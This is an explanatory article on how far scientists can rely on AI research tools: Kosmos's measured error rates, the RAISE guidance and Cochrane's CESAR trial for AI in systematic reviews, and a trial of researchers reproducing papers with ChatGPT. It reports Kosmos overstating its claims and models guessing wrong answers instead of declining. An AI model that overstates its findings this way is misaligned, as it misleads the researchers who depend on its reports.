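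Mitchener and colleagues suggest that Kosmos confuses statistically significant results with scientifically valuable ones, and their evaluators noted that it tends to overstate its claims. Faulty code sometimes crashes or returns an absurd number, which gives the agent a reason to try again, but an overconfident sentence produces no error message.

The 57.9 per cent figure for interpretations is generous because evaluators had to assume that the context was correct, so it excludes errors caused by faulty calculations. If an interpretation depends on one data analysis, and the two fail independently, the chance that both are sound is 0.855 × 0.579, or about 49 per cent.

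### How errors add up

A report can be right about most things and still be a poor basis for its main conclusion, because that conclusion may need many statements to be true. If it needs ten, each with the average 79.4 per cent chance of being right, and errors are independent, the chance that all ten hold is about 10 per cent (0.794^10). The chance is about 21 per cent for ten data-analysis statements and less than half of one per cent for ten interpretations.

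The statements in a Kosmos report are not independent, because the 25 or so claims in a typical discovery come from only eight or nine agent runs, about three per run. If the agent mixes up the mice in one run, every correlation from that run may be wrong. In the extreme case, where all ten statements in a chain depend on a single step with a 79.4 per cent chance of being right, the chance that all ten are right is also 79.4 per cent, compared with 10 per cent if they were independent. Shared errors therefore make the whole chain more likely to be right, but when it is wrong, several statements tend to be wrong together.

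Some conclusions also hold without all of their supporting statements. If three separate experiments point to the same gene, the conclusion may stand even if one of them is wrong. Repeated runs of one agent on one dataset add less support, because they can all make the same mistake. Mitchener and colleagues checked two of the discoveries this way, giving Edison's own data-analysis agent the same dataset and the claim to test. All five attempts supported the claim in each case. The team also tested both discoveries on other researchers' data, which is a better check.

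### How to spend a day checking

Suppose the biologist with the immune-cell data has eight hours to check one Kosmos discovery containing 25 claims, with roughly the same mix of claim types as in the accuracy study. Two of the checking times in the table, two hours for a data analysis and 15 minutes for a paper, come from Mitchener and colleagues, who used them to estimate human workloads. The 20 minutes for an interpretation is a guess.

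| Kind of statement | Claims | Expected errors | Time per check | Time for all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data analysis | 13 | 1.9 | 2 hours | 26 hours |
| Literature | 7 | 1.3 | 15 minutes | 1 hour 45 minutes |
| Interpretation | 5 | 2.1 | 20 minutes | 1 hour 40 minutes |

The biologist should start with the interpretations. Checking them takes less than two hours, covers about 40 per cent of the expected errors, and shows which of the other claims matter. If the report's main conclusion would not follow even from correct findings, there is little point in rerunning the code. The interpretations should also go to the most experienced person available, preferably one with no stake in the gene.

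A doctoral student could next check whether each cited paper supports the exact claim, including the species, the cell type and the direction of the effect. That leaves about four and a half hours, enough to redo two analyses. The best ones to redo are those the main conclusion depends on. Within them, the best steps to check are the early ones that many claims share, such as matching samples to labels or discarding damaged cells. The links help identify these steps because they show which claims come from the same notebook.

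Reading a notebook is quicker than redoing the analysis, so the biologist could skim several more. But someone who reads the agent's code may accept, without noticing, choices they would have to make themselves if they started from the raw data.

### A test by outsiders

In *When AI Does Science*, Nusrat and Nusrat (2025) ran a different kind of check on three of Kosmos's hypotheses in radiation biology. They tested whether randomly chosen genes would have done as well as the ones Kosmos picked.

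One hypothesis, which Kosmos had presented as an interesting discovery, was that the activity of five DNA-damage genes before irradiation predicts how strongly cells then activate the targets of p53, a protein that responds to damage. Across four cell types, the correlation was weak and opposite to the predicted direction (−0.40), and 75.6 per cent of random five-gene sets gave one at least as strong. Nusrat and Nusrat call the hypothesis refuted, which is too strong, because four data points could hardly have settled the question either way. Four items have only 24 possible orders, so even a perfect match or a perfect reversal would occur by chance one time in twelve.

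Kosmos also proposed two genes, OGT and CDO1, that might predict how breast cancer cells respond to radiation. OGT did no better than many random genes. CDO1 had a correlation of 0.70 with the response across 16 cell lines, which only 39 of 10,000 random genes matched. Nusrat and Nusrat count CDO1 as a well-supported discovery, but they acknowledge that they tested it on the same dataset in which Kosmos had found it. A search through thousands of genes will turn up a few high correlations by luck, so the result needs a test on new cell lines.

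The remaining hypothesis was that a set of 12 genes could predict whether prostate cancer returns after treatment. The set ranked 248 patients by risk better than about 98 per cent of random gene sets did, but the difference in risk was unremarkable. Nusrat and Nusrat class the hypothesis as plausible but uncertain.

Three hypotheses are too few to give a success rate. The method is still useful to a Kosmos user because following a link would not replace it. The linked notebook may calculate a correlation correctly but omit the comparison that shows how little the correlation means.

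### Was the SOD2 finding new?

Edison's best-known results include one about SOD2, an enzyme that protects cells from damage by reactive oxygen. Kosmos used Mendelian randomisation, a method that treats inherited genetic differences as a natural experiment. If people who inherit variants that raise their SOD2 level also have less heart scarring, the enzyme may be part of the cause. Kosmos found such an effect, and a separate analysis by human scientists found a similar one (−0.231 against −0.258). Each analysis identified 32 proteins with significant effects, 31 of them shared.

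The calculation therefore held up well, but the finding's novelty is disputed. Mitchener and colleagues count it among four "novel contributions to the scientific literature", yet place it under a heading about additional support for existing findings. Scientists had already documented the enzyme's role in mice, and an earlier human study had reported that SOD2 levels and heart scarring were correlated. The instructions to Kosmos specified the statistical methods and software, and collaborators who had developed the analysis pipeline were preparing their own paper.

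In Edison's launch announcement, Rodriques and Hinks (2025) concede that the role of SOD2 was known in mice and say that the new result supports its relevance in humans. Mitchener and colleagues add that the earlier human study showed only a correlation, whereas this analysis is evidence of a cause. These points reasonably support the modest claim that Kosmos contributed evidence about a protein researchers already suspected, but they are a weak defence of the word "discovery", which many readers will take to mean that nobody had thought of the idea.

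Links cannot settle a dispute like this, because a claim that nobody has published a finding before has no source to link to. Someone who knows the field has to search for earlier work, as with Co-Scientist's liver drugs.

The SOD2 report also contains a bad inference drawn from a good source. Kosmos proposed that a genetic variant disrupts the site where miR-222, a small regulatory molecule, attaches to the gene's messenger RNA. Published research shows that miR-222 attaches to that part of the messenger RNA and regulates the enzyme, but it does not give the exact position. The researchers checked databases of predicted attachment sites and found none that overlapped with the one Kosmos had named. A user who checked only that the paper linked miR-222 to SOD2 would have missed the problem.

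### The 2026 redesign

*How We Built Kosmos* (White, Skarlinski and colleagues, 2026) describes a substantial redesign. The original version took one prompt and built an elaborate analysis whether or not the question needed it. When asked whether a person could take two Claritin allergy tablets in a day, it built a complex model of how the body processes the drug. The new version is a persistent agent that writes its own code, discusses the approach with the user and responds to feedback. It can also make a web page showing its reasoning and progress.

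This removes one of the main weaknesses of the 2025 design, because a scientist can now stop a bad line of work early. Rodriques and Hinks had warned that Kosmos often went "down rabbit holes", especially in longer runs, and they often ran it several times on the same objective to see where it would go. Interrupting a run takes fewer resources than repeating it, but the user has to be paying attention.

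White, Braza and colleagues (2026) report in *Introducing PaperQA3* that Kosmos's literature search can now read figures and tables, while the previous version could use only text. This should help with claims whose evidence appears in a graph rather than in the abstract.

However, the 79.4 per cent figure describes the 2025 system. *How We Built Kosmos* gives no accuracy figure for the new one and doesn't say whether every statement is still linked to its source. The most useful thing in the original paper was the error rate for each kind of statement. The redesigned system may well be more accurate, but a laboratory choosing it today has no such published rates for it.

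Newer benchmarks give some idea of what the underlying language models can do, but they do not measure Kosmos itself. Edison built BixBench3 to test agents on analyses as large as a whole research study. Koch (2026) says in *BixBench3* that the design mirrors how scientists often work with agents, where the scientist chooses the research question. Edison Scientific (2026) ran 13 models on 20 of these tasks. Average scores ranged from 0.00 to 0.48, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored highest. The average attempt took 6.8 hours and cost $43. By mid-October 2026, Edison Scientific's *Benchmarks* page listed 20 models.

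OpenAI's *Introducing GeneBench-Pro* reports similar findings for difficult biological analyses. GPT-5.6 Sol passed 28.7 per cent of them at its highest reasoning level, or 31.5 per cent in a more expensive mode. GPT-5 had scored below 5 per cent when OpenAI began building the original version of the test. Models are improving quickly, and laboratories will have to repeat their own validation tests whenever a developer replaces the model inside a tool. These scores cannot be compared directly with 79.4 per cent, because completing a large analysis is harder than making one correct statement.

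### What the links leave to the scientist

A user who doubts a sentence can follow its link instead of reconstructing where it came from. The links also make errors easier to correct, because a scientist who finds a fault in one notebook can look for every other claim that cites it. An auditor can use the same links.

The user still has a lot to check in a whole report. At 25 claims for each of three or four discoveries, a run produces 75 to 100 claims. At the 2025 error rate, about 15 to 21 would be wrong, and the links do not show which ones. Mitchener and colleagues acknowledge that no automated method can reliably judge whether a claim is accurate, novel and significant, and that experts need a lot of time to find the valuable discoveries.

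Edison's publicity cites seven scientists who estimated that the findings from a 20-cycle run would have taken them an average of 6.14 months to produce. This estimate doesn't subtract the time needed to check the findings. If a laboratory spends three weeks checking a run and then drops the run's main conclusion, it may still have gained something, but less than six months of research.

The accuracy study also could not show whether Kosmos had chosen the right analyses, as Mitchener and colleagues point out. The links lead to work that the agent did, so the biologist still has to think of any controls it did not run.

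## Choosing a tool: the RAISE framework for systematic reviews

A laboratory that wants to use the redesigned Kosmos has no published error rates to consult. People who write systematic reviews have had similar trouble with their own tools, and some of them wrote guidance called RAISE (Responsible use of AI in evidence SynthEsis) on what developers should publish and what users should judge before relying on a tool.

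A systematic review brings together all the studies on one question, such as whether a drug prevents strokes. The team writes a protocol, searches databases, screens every record against fixed criteria, extracts data from the studies that qualify, assesses their quality and usually combines their results statistically. Most clinical guidelines depend on such reviews. *Faster yet Reliable Systematic Reviews with AI* (Tahmasebi, Eisele-Metzger and Gartlehner, 2026) states that the average review takes months or even years. Screening takes much of that time, because a team may have to go through tens of thousands of records to find a handful of studies.

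A screening tool that keeps an irrelevant record wastes a little of someone's time, but if it rejects a relevant one, probably nobody will look at that study again. Suppose five equally large trials have tested a drug, and four found that it cut strokes by 20 per cent while the fifth found that it raised them by 30 per cent. A simple average of all five gives a reduction of 10 per cent. If the tool rejects the fifth trial, the average reduction doubles to 20 per cent and the review loses the sign of possible harm.

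Tahmasebi and colleagues cite research in which human reviewers also made errors, most of them minor, in about 15 per cent of the data items they extracted. They describe a 2022 survey of people who produce reviews, health technology assessments and guidelines. In that survey, 89 per cent of respondents had used an automation tool, but users often abandoned the tools. The biggest obstacle was not knowing enough about how well a given tool performed.

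### Authors answer for the review and developers disclose

People from three groups started RAISE: Cochrane, an international network that reviews health research; the Campbell Collaboration, which does the same for social policy; and a group that promotes automation in reviews. Thomas and Hair, in *Introducing Responsible AI use in evidence SynthEsis (RAISE)*, say that more than 30 authors later joined and that 164 people answered an initial survey. The first version, from September 2024, was a single paper. RAISE now consists of three papers, which cover recommendations for practice, building and evaluating tools, and selecting and using them (RAISE 3). Version 4 came out in March 2026, according to Cochrane (2026).

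The recommendations differ by role. Review authors remain responsible for their review and should report how they used AI. Methodologists, who study how best to conduct reviews, should evaluate tools impartially. Organisations that produce reviews should include standards for AI in their policies. Development teams should disclose when a tool works best, where it fails and what interests they have in it.

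In November 2025 Cochrane, Campbell, JBI (a healthcare evidence organisation in Adelaide) and the Collaboration for Environmental Evidence adopted a joint position based on RAISE. *Position Statement on Artificial Intelligence (AI) Use in Evidence Synthesis* (Flemyng, Noel-Storr and colleagues, 2025) holds review authors accountable for a review's content, methods and findings, "including the decision to use AI". They may use a tool if they can show that it won't compromise the review's rigour or integrity.

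The four organisations want developers to publish clear information about how a tool works and its terms of use, full reports of how they trained, tested and validated it, and an open account of its strengths, limitations and biases. Flemyng and colleagues make developers responsible for assessing their own tools, but also advise authors to look for evaluations by independent methodologists.

### Five domains for a responsible handover

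RAISE 3 includes a checklist, the responsible handover framework, for a team to work through before adopting a tool. The checklist shares its name and many of its headings with the *Responsible Handover Framework* (2025), a version for AI tools of any kind from the charity Sense about Science. The table sets out what each side contributes.

| Domain | What the developer supplies | What the user judges |
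|---|---|---|
| Purpose | The intended task and expected benefit; for language models, the version and prompts | Whether the task matches the review, and whether people keep enough control |
| Data | The sources of the training, testing and validation data, with known gaps | Whether the data resemble the review's material, and whether the developer kept the sets separate |
| Validation | Published tests, in enough detail for others to repeat them | Whether the tests used suitable measures, and whether the results are good enough for this review |
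| Usability | Training, documentation, user support and prices | Whether the team has the skills, time and money to use the tool reliably |
| Transparency and terms | Licences, terms of use, funding and conflicts of interest | Whether the terms meet the team's legal and ethical obligations |

Flemyng and Lenkewitz's *Exploring responsible AI use in evidence synthesis* applies the checklist to an imaginary review of public health measures against the effects of climate change. A national government will use the review to make policy, time is short, and the team will update it as new studies appear. The team wants AI to screen titles and abstracts. If the tool performs well enough, it could make the decisions itself, with disagreements flagged and every decision open to audit. Otherwise, it would make suggestions and the team would decide.

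That choice affects the whole assessment, because evidence that a tool is useful as an assistant does not show that it can work alone. RAISE 3 also calls for a separate assessment of each AI system in a product, so good screening results do not count as evidence for the same product's data extraction. General chatbots tend to be poorly suited to systematic reviews. *Evaluating AI Performance in Systematic Literature Reviews for HEOR*, a case study from health economics, points out that they often lack audit trails and replicable screening decisions.

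Flemyng and Lenkewitz illustrate the data domain with two medical students. Kai scored 95 per cent after seeing a leaked exam paper, and Ren scored 68 per cent without one. Ren's mark better reflects what the student knows. Similarly, a tool may score misleadingly well on records that its developer also used to train it. Users of tools built on large language models usually cannot rule this out, because outsiders don't know what went into the training data. Published Cochrane reviews are an obvious risk, since many developers test their tools against them. The climate team would also have to ask whether the tests covered its subject, or mostly drug trials reported in English.

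For validation, the team looks at who ran the tests as well as the scores. It also has to consider whether performance could change over time, for instance when the developer replaces the model inside the tool. Sense about Science's version includes practical questions, such as who will fix the tool if its performance drops and whether there is a plan for going back to an earlier version.

A tool that is hard to use may not perform as well as it did in validation. Some tools require users to write the prompts that tell the language model what to include. Cochrane gave these tools lower priority when choosing candidates for a trial, because it doubted that ordinary review authors would get the advertised performance. It quotes RAISE, which describes writing prompts for a language model as "building an AI tool". A team that writes its own prompts therefore takes on part of the developer's job,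 and the developer's published accuracy may no longer apply.

Review teams need to read a tool's terms of use. Flemyng and Lenkewitz showed their audience three realistic clauses. One gave the company a licence to use and exploit anything a user submitted, another allowed it to train models on users' content, and a third barred it from letting any third party do so. Review teams often upload papers whose copyright belongs to publishers, so they may have no right to agree to the first clause.

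### Proceed, proceed with mitigations, or refuse

After the assessment, a team can proceed if strong evidence supports the tool for the proposed use, and the team understands the risks and can manage the limitations. The team can proceed with mitigations if the tool is promising but the evidence has gaps, or if the risks are moderate and the team can monitor them. Otherwise, the team should not proceed.

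Flemyng (2026), in *What factors should you consider when deciding whether to use AI tools*, says a team can stop at any point in the assessment, and gives these among the reasons:

- Nobody has published a validation in a relevant context, or others could not replicate the one that exists.
- The performance claims rest only on the developer's own studies, or on weak methods.
- The tool breaks the law or the policies of the user's organisation.
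- The terms allow the company to train on uploaded content, with no way to opt out.
- Users cannot monitor or audit what the tool does.
- The developer does not answer questions or is not open about the tool.

Applied strictly, the second reason would exclude many new tools, because developers are usually the first to test them. A team could instead respond by running its own test, which is the kind of mitigation RAISE 3 describes.

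Flemyng says the current recommendation for every tool based on a large language model or generative AI is to proceed with mitigations, because people understand so little about how these models work internally. RAISE 3's table is a little more permissive. The part Cochrane reproduced lists research agents such as Undermind and Elicit as "acceptable for use" in getting a first sense of the literature, but not in the formal search.

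The right way to guard against AI errors depends on the task. When AI drafts text or helps to formulate the question, a person verifies the output, typically by reading all of it. For screening, data extraction and quality assessment, checking every decision would use up the time saved, so the team validates the tool within the review.

### How much a test within the review can prove

The most important measure for screening is recall, also called sensitivity, the share of relevant records that the tool keeps. Suppose the climate team's search returns 10,000 records, of which 200 are relevant. A tool with 95 per cent recall keeps 190 of the relevant records and loses ten. Overall accuracy would be a poor measure, since a tool that rejected every record would be 98 per cent accurate.

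Before trusting the tool with all 10,000, the team could screen a random sample by hand and see whether the tool misses anything. Say the sample contains 60 relevant records and the tool keeps them all. That looks like perfect recall, but a tool with a modest miss rate could also get through 60 records by luck. If the true miss rate is p, the chance of no misses in n relevant records is (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 5 per cent gives the highest miss rate that the result leaves plausible:

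(1 − p)^60 = 0.05, so p ≈ 0.049

By the statistical rule of three, after n trials with no failures, the upper limit of the 95 per cent confidence interval for the failure rate is about 3/n. Here that is 3/60, or 5 per cent. At that rate the tool would miss about seven of the 140 relevant records outside the sample.

Even this modest assurance takes a lot of work. Only one record in 50 is relevant, so the team has to read about 3,000 records, nearly a third of the whole search, to find 60 relevant ones. To bring the limit down to 1 per cent, it would need 300 relevant records, more than the review contains. A team updating an older review can save time by testing the tool on the studies included in the original version. But those studies may be in the language model's training data, particularly if the review is online, and then the test resembles Kai's exam.

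The team could also keep a human screener and add the tool as a second one, keeping any record that either selects. Flemyng and colleagues cite an estimate that a single person screening abstracts misses 13 per cent of relevant studies, which would be 26 of the 200. If the tool misses 5 per cent and its errors are independent of the person's, the two together would miss about one study (200 × 0.13 × 0.05). The real number is probably higher, because an abstract that leaves out a crucial detail can cause both to miss the study. This arrangement still needs much weaker evidence than using the tool alone, because the tool can only add to the records the person has kept.

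### Why nobody has agreed what is good enough

These calculations don't determine how many lost studies are acceptable in a review, and RAISE includes no accepted threshold for how well a tool should perform or how confident the user should be in that performance. According to Cochrane (2025), this is partly because the field has never agreed how correct a review should be when people do all the work, so there is no fixed standard for judging a tool. The acceptable error also varies with the review. Losing ten small studies out of 200 may leave the conclusion of a broad overview unchanged, while losing one of five trials reversed much of the conclusion in the stroke example.

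Cochrane needed thresholds anyway for its own trial, the Cochrane Evaluation of (Semi-)Automated Review methods, or CESAR. Flemyng gives the figures as of June 2026:

| Measure | Minimum | Target |
|---|---|---|
| Recall in screening | 80% | 95% |
| Specificity in full-text screening | 50% | 60% |
| Recall in data extraction | 92% | 97% |
| Major errors in data extraction | 3% at most | 2% at most |
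| Usability score | 57 | 75 |

Specificity is the share of irrelevant records that the tool correctly rejects. The researchers drop a tool as too inaccurate if its estimated performance is below the minimum, or if the upper end of its 95 per cent confidence interval is below the target. The second rule is less strict for small samples. If the target is 95 per cent recall, they would drop a tool that finds 180 of 200 relevant studies, because its recall is 90 per cent and its interval ends at about 93 or 94 per cent. They would keep a tool that finds 54 of 60, which also has 90 per cent recall, because its interval extends past 95 per cent.

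The recall thresholds come from a survey of people who produce and use reviews. According to Gartlehner, in *Cochrane Evaluation of (Semi-) Automated Review Methods*, three-quarters of users expected a tool to exceed the minimum, and only a quarter expected it to exceed the target. The thresholds therefore reflect what people want from a tool, not how much error a review can contain before its conclusion changes. They have also changed since Gartlehner's slides of April 2026, which had a lower minimum for recall in data extraction (90 per cent) and a higher target (98 per cent).

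### What CESAR will test

*Cochrane evaluation of (semi-)automated review methods* (Gartlehner, Banda and colleagues, 2026) describes CESAR as an adaptive platform study, a design borrowed from drug trials. In these trials, several treatments share one control group, and researchers can add or drop treatments without starting again. In CESAR, the treatments are AI tools and the control is the usual human process, in which two trained people work independently. The design suits AI tools because a tool may have changed by the time a conventional study of it comes out.

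The researchers plan to use up to about 15 updates of Cochrane reviews and to assign the tools at random. They will compare human, semi-automated and fully automated versions of abstract screening, full-text screening and data extraction. They will measure accuracy and the total time taken to produce a verified output, so that time spent checking counts against any time saved. They will also run the fully automated tasks ten times in a day to see whether the answers stay the same.

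They will also examine how errors affect a review's findings. A major error could lead to a wrong conclusion if uncorrected, while an inconsequential difference most likely would not affect the interpretation. Gartlehner, in *What makes Cochrane's new AI study innovative*, says that many people find AI acceptable as long as it does not change a review's conclusions, but nobody has yet measured how often it does. Such measurements could eventually give thresholds a better basis than a survey of expectations.

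CESAR is limited by its convenience sample of reviews and its exploratory statistical analysis. Many of the same people wrote RAISE and the position statement and now run the trial, so it will not be an independent test of their approach. Gartlehner, the principal investigator, discloses that RTI International, one of his institutions, has held shares since 2024 in the company behind Nested Knowledge, one of the two tools in the trial. He reports no personal relationship with either tool. In September 2026, Cochrane expected findings later that year.

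### Other results on screening and extraction

AI tools already perform well enough to make thresholds a practical question. *Evaluating AI-Assisted Systematic Literature Review*, a 2026 conference abstract, reports that an AI workflow screened abstracts from 108 Cochrane reviews with 96.9 per cent sensitivity and 92.5 per cent specificity. In a separate test of the search stage, the workflow retrieved 95.0 per cent of the relevant studies on average. Losses at the two stages compound, so a review that used the workflow for both would keep roughly 92 per cent of the relevant studies (0.95 × 0.969) and miss about one in twelve.

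The same abstract shows why users have to recalculate published figures for their own searches. About 70 per cent of the records that the workflow kept were relevant. But 15 per cent of all the test records were relevant, compared with only 2 per cent in the climate team's search. With the same sensitivity and specificity, the workflow would keep about 194 relevant records and 735 irrelevant ones from that search, so only about one in five of the records it kept would be relevant.

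*Will generative AI help solve systematic literature reviews*, a preprint on a two-year research programme, reports sensitivity of at least 99 per cent in full-text screening, but specificity of only 6 to 22 per cent. The researchers had tuned the system to avoid missing studies, so it also kept most of the irrelevant papers. Its specificity would fall far below CESAR's minimum of 50 per cent.

In data extraction, the same programme found a median accuracy of 100 per cent and a median completeness of 92 per cent. The data the system extracted were nearly always right, but it missed some results, especially in studies with non-significant findings. These gaps could make treatments look more effective in a review than they are. Someone who checks only the numbers in the table would not notice the missing results.

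Comparisons with human reviewers can favour an AI tool. Bobrovitz (2025), in *Automation of Systematic Reviews with Large Language Models*, reports that the otto-SR system found 96.7 per cent of relevant studies in screening, against 81.7 per cent for the usual process with two human reviewers. Its accuracy on data extraction was 93.1 per cent, against 79.7 per cent for people. At these screening rates, the climate review would lose seven relevant studies with the system and 37 with human reviewers. The comparison comes from otto-SR's developers, so it would need independent support under RAISE, but it is still a reason not to assume that refusing a tool is the safe choice.

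### The language model inside the tool

Many of these products run on a general language model from another company, and teams sometimes use such a model directly. The models differ widely in how often they give a wrong answer instead of declining to answer. Artificial Analysis, an independent testing firm, measures this with AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge. Its "hallucination rate" is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions the model did not answer correctly, including those it declined to answer. This differs from the share of all answers that are wrong.

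Artificial Analysis put the rate at 59 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra at maximum effort in *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index...* (November 2026). Its *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1...* (October 2026) reported 50 per cent for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 at maximum effort, 11 per cent for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at high effort, and 4 per cent for Gemini 4 Argon. Suppose two models each answer 60 out of 100 questions correctly. A model with a rate of 59 per cent would answer about 24 of the other 40 wrongly and decline to answer 16. A model with a rate of 4 per cent would answer about two wrongly and decline 38.

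Users need to know both how many questions a model gets right and how often it guesses wrongly on the rest, because a low rate of wrong guesses does not guarantee fewer errors overall. Out of 100 questions, a model that gets 95 right and guesses wrongly on 59 per cent of the rest makes about three errors, while one that gets 50 right and guesses wrongly on 11 per cent of the rest makes between five and six.

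The test also differs from review work, where the tool usually has access to the paper. The closest parallel is extracting an item that the paper doesn't report. A model that tends to guess may fill in a plausible number, while a more cautious one leaves a blank that a person will notice. The climate team could test this directly by choosing 20 papers that don't give a dropout rate and counting how often the tool supplies one.

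### Developers comply only if they choose to

RAISE's obligations are easier to enforce on reviewers than on developers. Cochrane can reject a review if its authors have not justified their use of AI, and journals have their own disclosure rules. A developer that publishes nothing may lose some careful customers, but RAISE gives nobody the power to penalise it. Duckett's *Scientists publish handover script to guard against AI technology harm* reports a similar warning from Sense about Science that software and apps, unlike drugs and medical devices, have no rules covering their safe development and rollout.

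Cochrane's search for tools for CESAR gives some idea of how far developers comply when they have a reason to. Cochrane received 48 proposals, and 18 passed an initial screening for suitability for the tasks, readiness and price. The nine with the highest scores went to expert advisers, who removed two for lacking publicly available evaluation studies. Cochrane also declined to shortlist tools whose developers would share their validation studies only under a non-disclosure agreement. According to Gartlehner's slides, the nine finalists scored between 5 and 8 out of 10 for alignment with RAISE. The two that Cochrane chose, Nested Knowledge and Laser AI, scored 8 and 6.

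These developers were competing for the attention of one of the best-known organisations in the field, so developers as a whole probably do worse. Cochrane also judged the proposals on what the developers supplied, without trying the tools. At that stage, it would have struggled to catch a developer that left out an unfavourable test, although under RAISE developers should publish null results.

Asking developers for information can help. Flemyng says that many developers don't know what reviewers expect of them, and that some made information public after Cochrane contacted them. For the tools in CESAR, Cochrane also signed contracts covering matters such as data protection and intellectual property. A doctoral student with a small review has much less influence, particularly over the company behind a general chatbot. If the company doesn't reply, the student can either do without the tool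 or test it within the review, which means reading some 3,000 records.

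## A randomised trial of researchers checking papers with and without AI

Cochrane designed its CESAR trial to compare human, semi-automated and fully automated work on systematic reviews. Researchers have already completed a similar three-way comparison for a related task, checking whether published results hold up. In *AI-Assisted Teams Outperform AI-Led Teams but Not Human-Only Teams* (*Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, 2026), Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues divided 288 researchers into 103 teams, which checked social science papers without AI, with ChatGPT as an assistant, or with ChatGPT in charge.

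This checking is expensive. Brodeur and colleagues cite costs of about $365 to reproduce a study, averaged across ten leading economics journals, and about $750 per article for data editing at the American Economic Association. If ChatGPT could do part of the job, journals could check many more papers.

### A day with someone else's code

The organisers held seven one-day events between February and November 2024, the first as a pilot. Participants ranged from master's students to professors. The organisers randomly formed teams of about three people who used the same statistics program (Stata or R), then randomly assigned each team to a condition. This produced 33 human-only teams, 35 AI-assisted teams and 35 AI-led teams.

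At nine in the morning, each team received a paper from economics, political science or psychology, along with its authors' data and code. Every event included two papers with coding errors that the lead researchers had found earlier and kept quiet about. The teams had up to seven hours for three tasks:

- **Reproduce** a few chosen results by running the authors' code on the authors' data. The organisers had managed this beforehand with small changes, such as correcting file paths.
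- **Find errors** in the code or data. An error counted as major if it could affect the paper's claims, for example by distorting the main outcome variable. Minor errors were easy to fix and left the claims standing.
- **Propose and run two robustness checks**, extra calculations that test whether a result survives other reasonable choices. A good check had to be clear, feasible, new and relevant to the credibility of the method. Rerunning the analysis with a major error corrected also counted.

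The human-only teams could not use any AI, while the assisted teams could use ChatGPT as much as they liked. The AI-led teams could not read the paper or look at the data and code. They had to upload the material to ChatGPT and follow its guidance, and they could run analyses on their own computers only with code that ChatGPT had written. The organisers relied on these teams to follow the rules honestly.

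Both groups with ChatGPT took a one-hour training course and had paid access to GPT-4 or GPT-4o, OpenAI's main models at the time. All participants were offered co-authorship of the final paper, regardless of how well their team did.

### Fewer major errors with an assistant

The differences in the table are relative to the human-only teams, with 95 per cent confidence intervals in brackets. All except the time differences come from the trial's regressions, which adjust for team size, skill, attendance, event and software, so they don't exactly match the raw averages.

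| Outcome | Human-only | AI-assisted | AI-led | Difference, assisted | Difference, AI-led |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reproduced the results | 31 of 33 (94%) | 32 of 35 (91%) | 13 of 35 (37%) | −2 points (−14 to 11) | −59 points (−77 to −41) |
| Major errors found per team | 1.70 | 0.74 | 0.23 | −1.02 (−1.74 to −0.30) | −1.34 (−2.02 to −0.66) |
| Minor errors found per team | 1.00 | 1.40 | 0.69 | 0.31 (−0.46 to 1.08) | −0.33 (−1.03 to 0.37) |
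| Proposed two good checks | 29 of 33 (88%) | 30 of 35 (86%) | 22 of 35 (63%) | −1 point (−22 to 19) | −25 points (−46 to −4) |
| Minutes to reproduce | 82 | 93 | 180 | 11 (−22 to 45) | 98 (55 to 141) |

The average times include only the teams that reproduced their results. This makes the AI-led condition look better than it was, because 22 of its teams never did. The intervals around these times are approximate, calculated from the published averages and spreads.

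The assisted teams did about as well as the human-only teams on everything except major errors, but the trial was too small to show that the two groups were equal. For reproduction, for example, the interval runs from assisted teams doing 14 points worse to doing 11 points better. Reproduction also left little room for improvement, since 94 per cent of the human-only teams managed it. ChatGPT might have had more chance to help with a harder reproduction, such as one with missing files or undocumented steps.

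Human-only teams reported an average of about 1.7 major errors, assisted teams about 0.7, and AI-led teams about 0.2. The difference between human-only and assisted teams is fairly convincing statistically (p = 0.006 after adjustment), though a simple comparison of the averages only just reaches the usual threshold (p = 0.049). The counts also varied widely, with a standard deviation of about 2.6 among human-only teams, so a few of those teams with long lists probably account for much of the difference.

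No group found errors reliably, and the average team missed about 85 per cent of the known ones. Judging by the adjusted differences, human-only teams missed nearly 80 per cent and AI-led teams about 15 percentage points more. A journal that relied on one team working for one day, with or without AI, would miss most of the errors in a paper's code.

All the human-only and AI-assisted teams proposed at least one good robustness check. Six of the 35 AI-led teams proposed no good ones, mostly because their checks were unclear or repeated analyses already in the paper.

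In focus groups held in April 2025, participants from assisted teams said that ChatGPT had sped up their work, but the measured times show no such gain. Only 11 people from those teams took part, and all already knew the trial's main results. They may have been remembering individual chores that did go faster, such as finding a file or writing routine code. Surveys of time saved also rely on memory, and checking the output uses up some of the savings they report. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (Gusev and Bernal Neira, 2026) cites a survey of 637 scientists in the United States and the United Kingdom. Of those who said AI saved them time, 46 per cent spent more than a quarter of the saved time checking its output.

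### Why did the assisted teams miss more?

Because the organisers assigned teams at random, the gap in major errors is good evidence that being given ChatGPT made teams worse at this task. But the assisted teams received access, training and a different understanding of the day's purpose, and the trial doesn't show which of these made them worse.

Automation bias is an obvious possible cause. A team might ask ChatGPT whether a script looks right and move on when told that it does. But teams that used ChatGPT less found fewer errors than heavier users, the opposite of what might be expected if automation bias were the main cause. That difference was not statistically significant, and teams chose how much to use ChatGPT. Assisted teams also reported no more false errors than human-only teams, which suggests that they were not just copying whatever ChatGPT flagged. They could still have overlooked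 errors that ChatGPT failed to mention. Measuring that would have required controlling ChatGPT's advice, as the trials with physicians did by planting mistakes in the advice they gave.

Divided attention is also a plausible explanation, since people aren't reading code while they write prompts and read replies. A shortage of time is less likely, because the assisted teams that reproduced their results took about an hour and a half on average, which left more than five hours for the other tasks. But the published outcomes don't show how teams spent those hours, and teams could go home early.

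An hour of training may also have been too little for people new to ChatGPT. Among assisted teams, those with more AI experience found errors somewhat faster (p ≈ 0.07), and they also seemed faster than human-only teams. This fits the idea that unfamiliarity with the tool slowed the less experienced teams, but the groups were small, and people with more AI experience may also be better programmers.

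ChatGPT may have been poorly suited to some teams' work. It ran its own analyses in Python, while the papers' code was in Stata or R, and human-only teams working in Stata found more major errors than any other group. If ChatGPT handled Stata badly, that could have held back the AI-assisted teams using it. But the Stata and R teams worked on different papers, so the difference may come from the errors in those papers.

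All participants knew which condition they were in. Brodeur and colleagues suggest that strong programmers may have tried harder in human-only teams, while those with ChatGPT left some of the responsibility to it. They add that the same could happen in ordinary research. If it did, it would be a drawback of the tool rather than a flaw in the experiment.

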